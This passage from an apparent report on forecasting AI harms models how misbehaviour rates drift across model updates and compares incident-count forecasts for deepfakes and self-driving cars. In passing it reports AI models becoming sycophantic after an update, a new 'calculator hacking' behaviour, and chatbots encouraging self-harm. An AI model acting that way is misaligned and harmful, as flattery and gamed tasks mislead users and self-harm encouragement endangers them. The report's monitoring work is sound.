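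If updates come at regular intervals, V grows in proportion to time, and the exponent in the range grows with the square root of time. Doubling the horizon from 26 to 52 weeks therefore raises the factor from 6.4 to 14. If the exponent doubled too, the factor would rise to 41 (6.4²).

The average outcome also rises with the horizon, because a rate of 10 per 100,000 can rise by 100 but fall by no more than 10. In this model the average is exp(V/2) times the current rate. After 52 weeks and eight updates it is about 25 per 100,000, even though the rate is as likely to fall as to rise. A developer that hires only enough reviewers for the central forecast of 10 would, on average, have too few.

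### Estimating the drift and the jumps

A developer with weekly misbehaviour rates for several versions could estimate σ and τ from its own records. If two weeks are h weeks and k updates apart, the squared difference between the logarithms of their rates should average hσ² + kτ², plus a constant for sampling noise. The constant helps separate noise in the weekly counts from drift, since only drift makes distant weeks differ more than neighbouring ones.

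Sampling noise also makes the starting rate uncertain. A rate of 10 per 100,000 measured on 200,000 replies comes from only 20 cases, so sampling noise adds about 1/20, or 0.05, to the variance. This widens the four-week range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 1.8. With only two recorded cases, sampling noise adds roughly as much variance as a year of drift.

Published rates allow a rough check of the illustrative values. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in the rate of disallowed content between successive GPT-5 models, covering nine kinds of content across three updates. The median change was a factor of 1.5. For one update and eight weeks of drift, roughly the average gap between their measurements, the illustrative values give a median change of a factor of 1.4 and a 95% range of a factor of 2.6 either way. Only one or two of the 27 changes should have fallen outside that range,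 but four did. The largest two, factors of 17.9 and 5.6, were both for extremism, where the earlier rates came from a few replies at most, so chance may explain much of their size.

Most developers will have only a few updates from which to estimate τ. If eight past updates give an estimate of 0.4, a 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.27 to 0.77. After 52 weeks and eight more updates, the forecast range extends by a factor of 8 in either direction if τ is 0.27, and by a factor of 88 if τ is 0.77.

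### What happens if the assumptions change

In the model, the rate can drift without limit, but developers usually try to correct a rate that has risen. If updates come every six and a half weeks and each one also removes half of the difference between the logarithm of the rate and its usual level, the 95% range stops growing after about three updates and never exceeds a factor of 3 in either direction. If each update removes only a tenth of the difference, the range levels off at a factor of about 8.

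Developers can correct a rise in harmful behaviour only if they measure that behaviour. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update, and a rise in a very rare behaviour can take years to detect. Developers also have little reason to reverse a fall in harmful behaviour, so correction limits rises more than falls.

Rare large jumps have the opposite effect. Suppose that one update in 20, besides its normal jump, multiplies or divides the rate by ten. A record of eight updates has a 66% chance of containing none of these large jumps, so a forecaster could estimate τ at 0.4 and give the usual range of a factor of 14 either way. Over the next eight updates, the true rate would fall outside that range about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

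The number of updates may also be unknown, especially to outsiders. If a forecaster thinks 2 and 16 updates in the next year are equally likely, the 95% range is a factor of about 18. If the forecaster knew there would be 9 updates, the average of 2 and 16, the factor would be 15.5. An unknown schedule matters more if updates tend to push the rate in one direction. If each update lowers the rate by about 10% on average, 2 updates lower the central forecast by 18% and 16 lower it by 80%.

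Extending a trend instead of assuming no change adds another source of error. With τ at 0.4, the average effect of eight past updates has a standard error of about 0.14. Extending that average over the next eight updates multiplies the error by eight, which adds 1.28 to the variance, the same amount that the new jumps add. The range after 52 weeks grows from a factor of 14 to a factor of 31. This helps explain why assuming no change can beat a fitted line even when updates do have some average effect.

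None of these versions of the model can forecast a behaviour that did not exist before, because there is no current rate to start from. A forecaster could estimate how often updates introduce new ones, but Williams and colleagues' record for ChatGPT contains only one new behaviour, calculator hacking, in three updates. That is compatible with a true frequency from 0.8% to 91% per update, so the chance of at least one new behaviour in the next eight updates could be as low as 7% or close to 100%. These figures also do not measure how common or harmful the behaviour would be.

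### Forecasts of AI incidents

Outsiders rarely see a developer's misbehaviour rates, so public forecasts tend to predict the number of reported incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods that health agencies use to track disease outbreaks. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports. One case study covers deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. The database contained 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025.

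The monthly count rose in steps, averaging 0.7 from October 2021 to December 2022, 6.7 from then until January 2025, and 13.2 from February to September 2025. A forecaster who had extended the 2022 level would have underestimated the count over the next two years by a factor of nearly ten.

#### Correcting for late reports

Incident counts for the most recent months tend to be too low because some incidents enter the database long after they happen. For example, one of the 108 entries added between November 2025 and January 2026 dates from 2020 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

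Abraham and colleagues correct for this by dividing each recent count by the share of incidents that normally reach the database in the time elapsed. If 80% normally arrive within a month, a count of 8 for last month becomes 10. They apply the correction to the last four months, because 97.7% of the deepfake incidents since 2021 were in the database within four months. They cap the multiplier at five, so one extra report can add up to five incidents to a month's estimate. Every forecast therefore starts from the least certain part of the series, its most recent months.

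#### Three models and three answers

Abraham and colleagues then fitted three standard forecasting models to the corrected series and forecast the next 12 months.

| Model | How it extends the series | Incidents a month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | From recent changes and recent forecast errors | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet | Along a trend line that can bend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |
| Gaussian process | Along a smooth curve that returns to an average | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |

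The highest forecast is 6.3 times the lowest, and the intervals for Prophet and the Gaussian process do not overlap, so at least one of those intervals must be wrong. A persistence forecast of 13.2 a month, the recent average, is inside Prophet's interval but outside the other two. Abraham and colleagues report a 46.7% divergence between the models, defined as the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts divided by the highest. By that definition, the forecasts in the table diverge by 84%. The gap between Prophet and ARIMA alone is 46%, so the published figure may leave out the Gaussian process.

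Each interval shows how far the count might stray from that model's forecast, assuming the model has the right structure. It leaves out the uncertainty about which structure is right. All three models used the same history, which is not enough to tell whether the 2025 level is a new plateau, a step in a continuing rise or a temporary peak. More data from before 2025 would narrow each interval without bringing the forecasts closer together.

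One way to include this disagreement is to give each model an equal chance of being right. The total variance is then the average variance within the models, about 3.6, plus the variance between their central forecasts, about 32, so disagreement between models accounts for 90% of the total. The combined 95% range is about 0.4 to 20 incidents a month. Even this range may be too narrow, since all three models could be wrong.

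Abraham and colleagues also average the three forecasts, which gives 9.3 a month, but they give no interval for this average. They recommend planning for several scenarios instead of relying on it. The forecast period ended in September 2026, and nobody appears to have published the actual count yet. Late reports will keep arriving, so a fair comparison has to wait until about January 2027.

A single model can also fail to show that uncertainty grows over time. Abraham and colleagues' ARIMA model forecast 0.8 self-driving car incidents a month, with the same interval, −0.9 to 2.5, for the first month and the twelfth. The fitted model treats about 95% of each month's forecast error as temporary, so errors barely accumulate. The constant width is reasonable if that is right, but the model can't represent a lasting jump in incidents, such as one caused by a new company putting a large fleet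 on the road. The negative lower limit is also impossible for a count.

### What an incident count measures

Even a perfect forecast of incident counts would not show whether AI systems were becoming more harmful. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate a count into three factors: the amount of use, the harm per use, and the chance that someone reports the harm. For example, the count would double if use doubled, harm per use fell by a third and the chance of a report rose by half, even though the system had become safer.

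A forecast of the count therefore has to allow for uncertainty in all three. If each is uncertain by a factor of two either way, and the uncertainties are independent, the count is uncertain by a factor of 3.3 either way. Retraining directly affects only the harm per use, and for deepfakes much also depends on how people choose to use the tools.

Reporting can change for reasons unrelated to the systems. The database's editors added about 109 incidents of all kinds from February to April 2026, judging by its entry numbers. The August edition of Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* gives 148 for the following three months. The increase could reflect more incidents, more press coverage or more work by the editors. The OECD (2025), which runs a similar monitor, notes that AI incidents seem to get more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

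Self-driving cars allow a direct check because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the incidents in the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly figures had a correlation of only 0.12, or at most 0.20 after allowing for a delay of up to six months. When Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in the database rose because the suspension attracted press coverage, so a forecaster with only the database would have thought the danger was increasing.

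Dividing counts by use can also change the apparent trend in risk. No official figures exist for the use of deepfake tools, so Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the popularity of eight programs on GitHub. Counts were the highest on record from February to September 2025, but after the researchers adjusted for estimated use and media attention, the risk was close to its historical average. They leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky relative to their use or the popularity measure had grown faster than actual use.

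The count also depends on what qualifies as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because the same failure can recur many times or affect many people at once. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries covered many people, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, so the estimated number of harmful conversations that year was between about 10,000 and 110,000. The number of entries rose sixfold while the estimated harm rose at least 5,000-fold, so a forecast of one would have been of little use for predicting the other.

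Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. They use this rule for past and present harm, but it is also a reasonable limit for forecasts. In the drift-and-jump example, the 95% range reaches that width after about 40 weeks with regular updates.

### Has anyone measured how accuracy falls with the horizon?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how quickly forecasts about AI harms lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. The closest work concerns capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will match human performance across a wide range of tasks. In the latest large expert survey it cites, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Long-range forecasts can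 therefore change quickly, but their accuracy is unknown because the event has not happened.

To measure how accuracy declines, researchers would have to forecast the same misbehaviour rate at several horizons, such as one, three and twelve months, and across one, two and four updates. They would have to record the forecasts in advance and compare the errors at each horizon with those of a persistence forecast, which assumes the rate stays the same. The time between updates would also have to vary. If every update came exactly six weeks after the last, researchers could not tell from the errors how much of the uncertainty came from time and how much from retraining.
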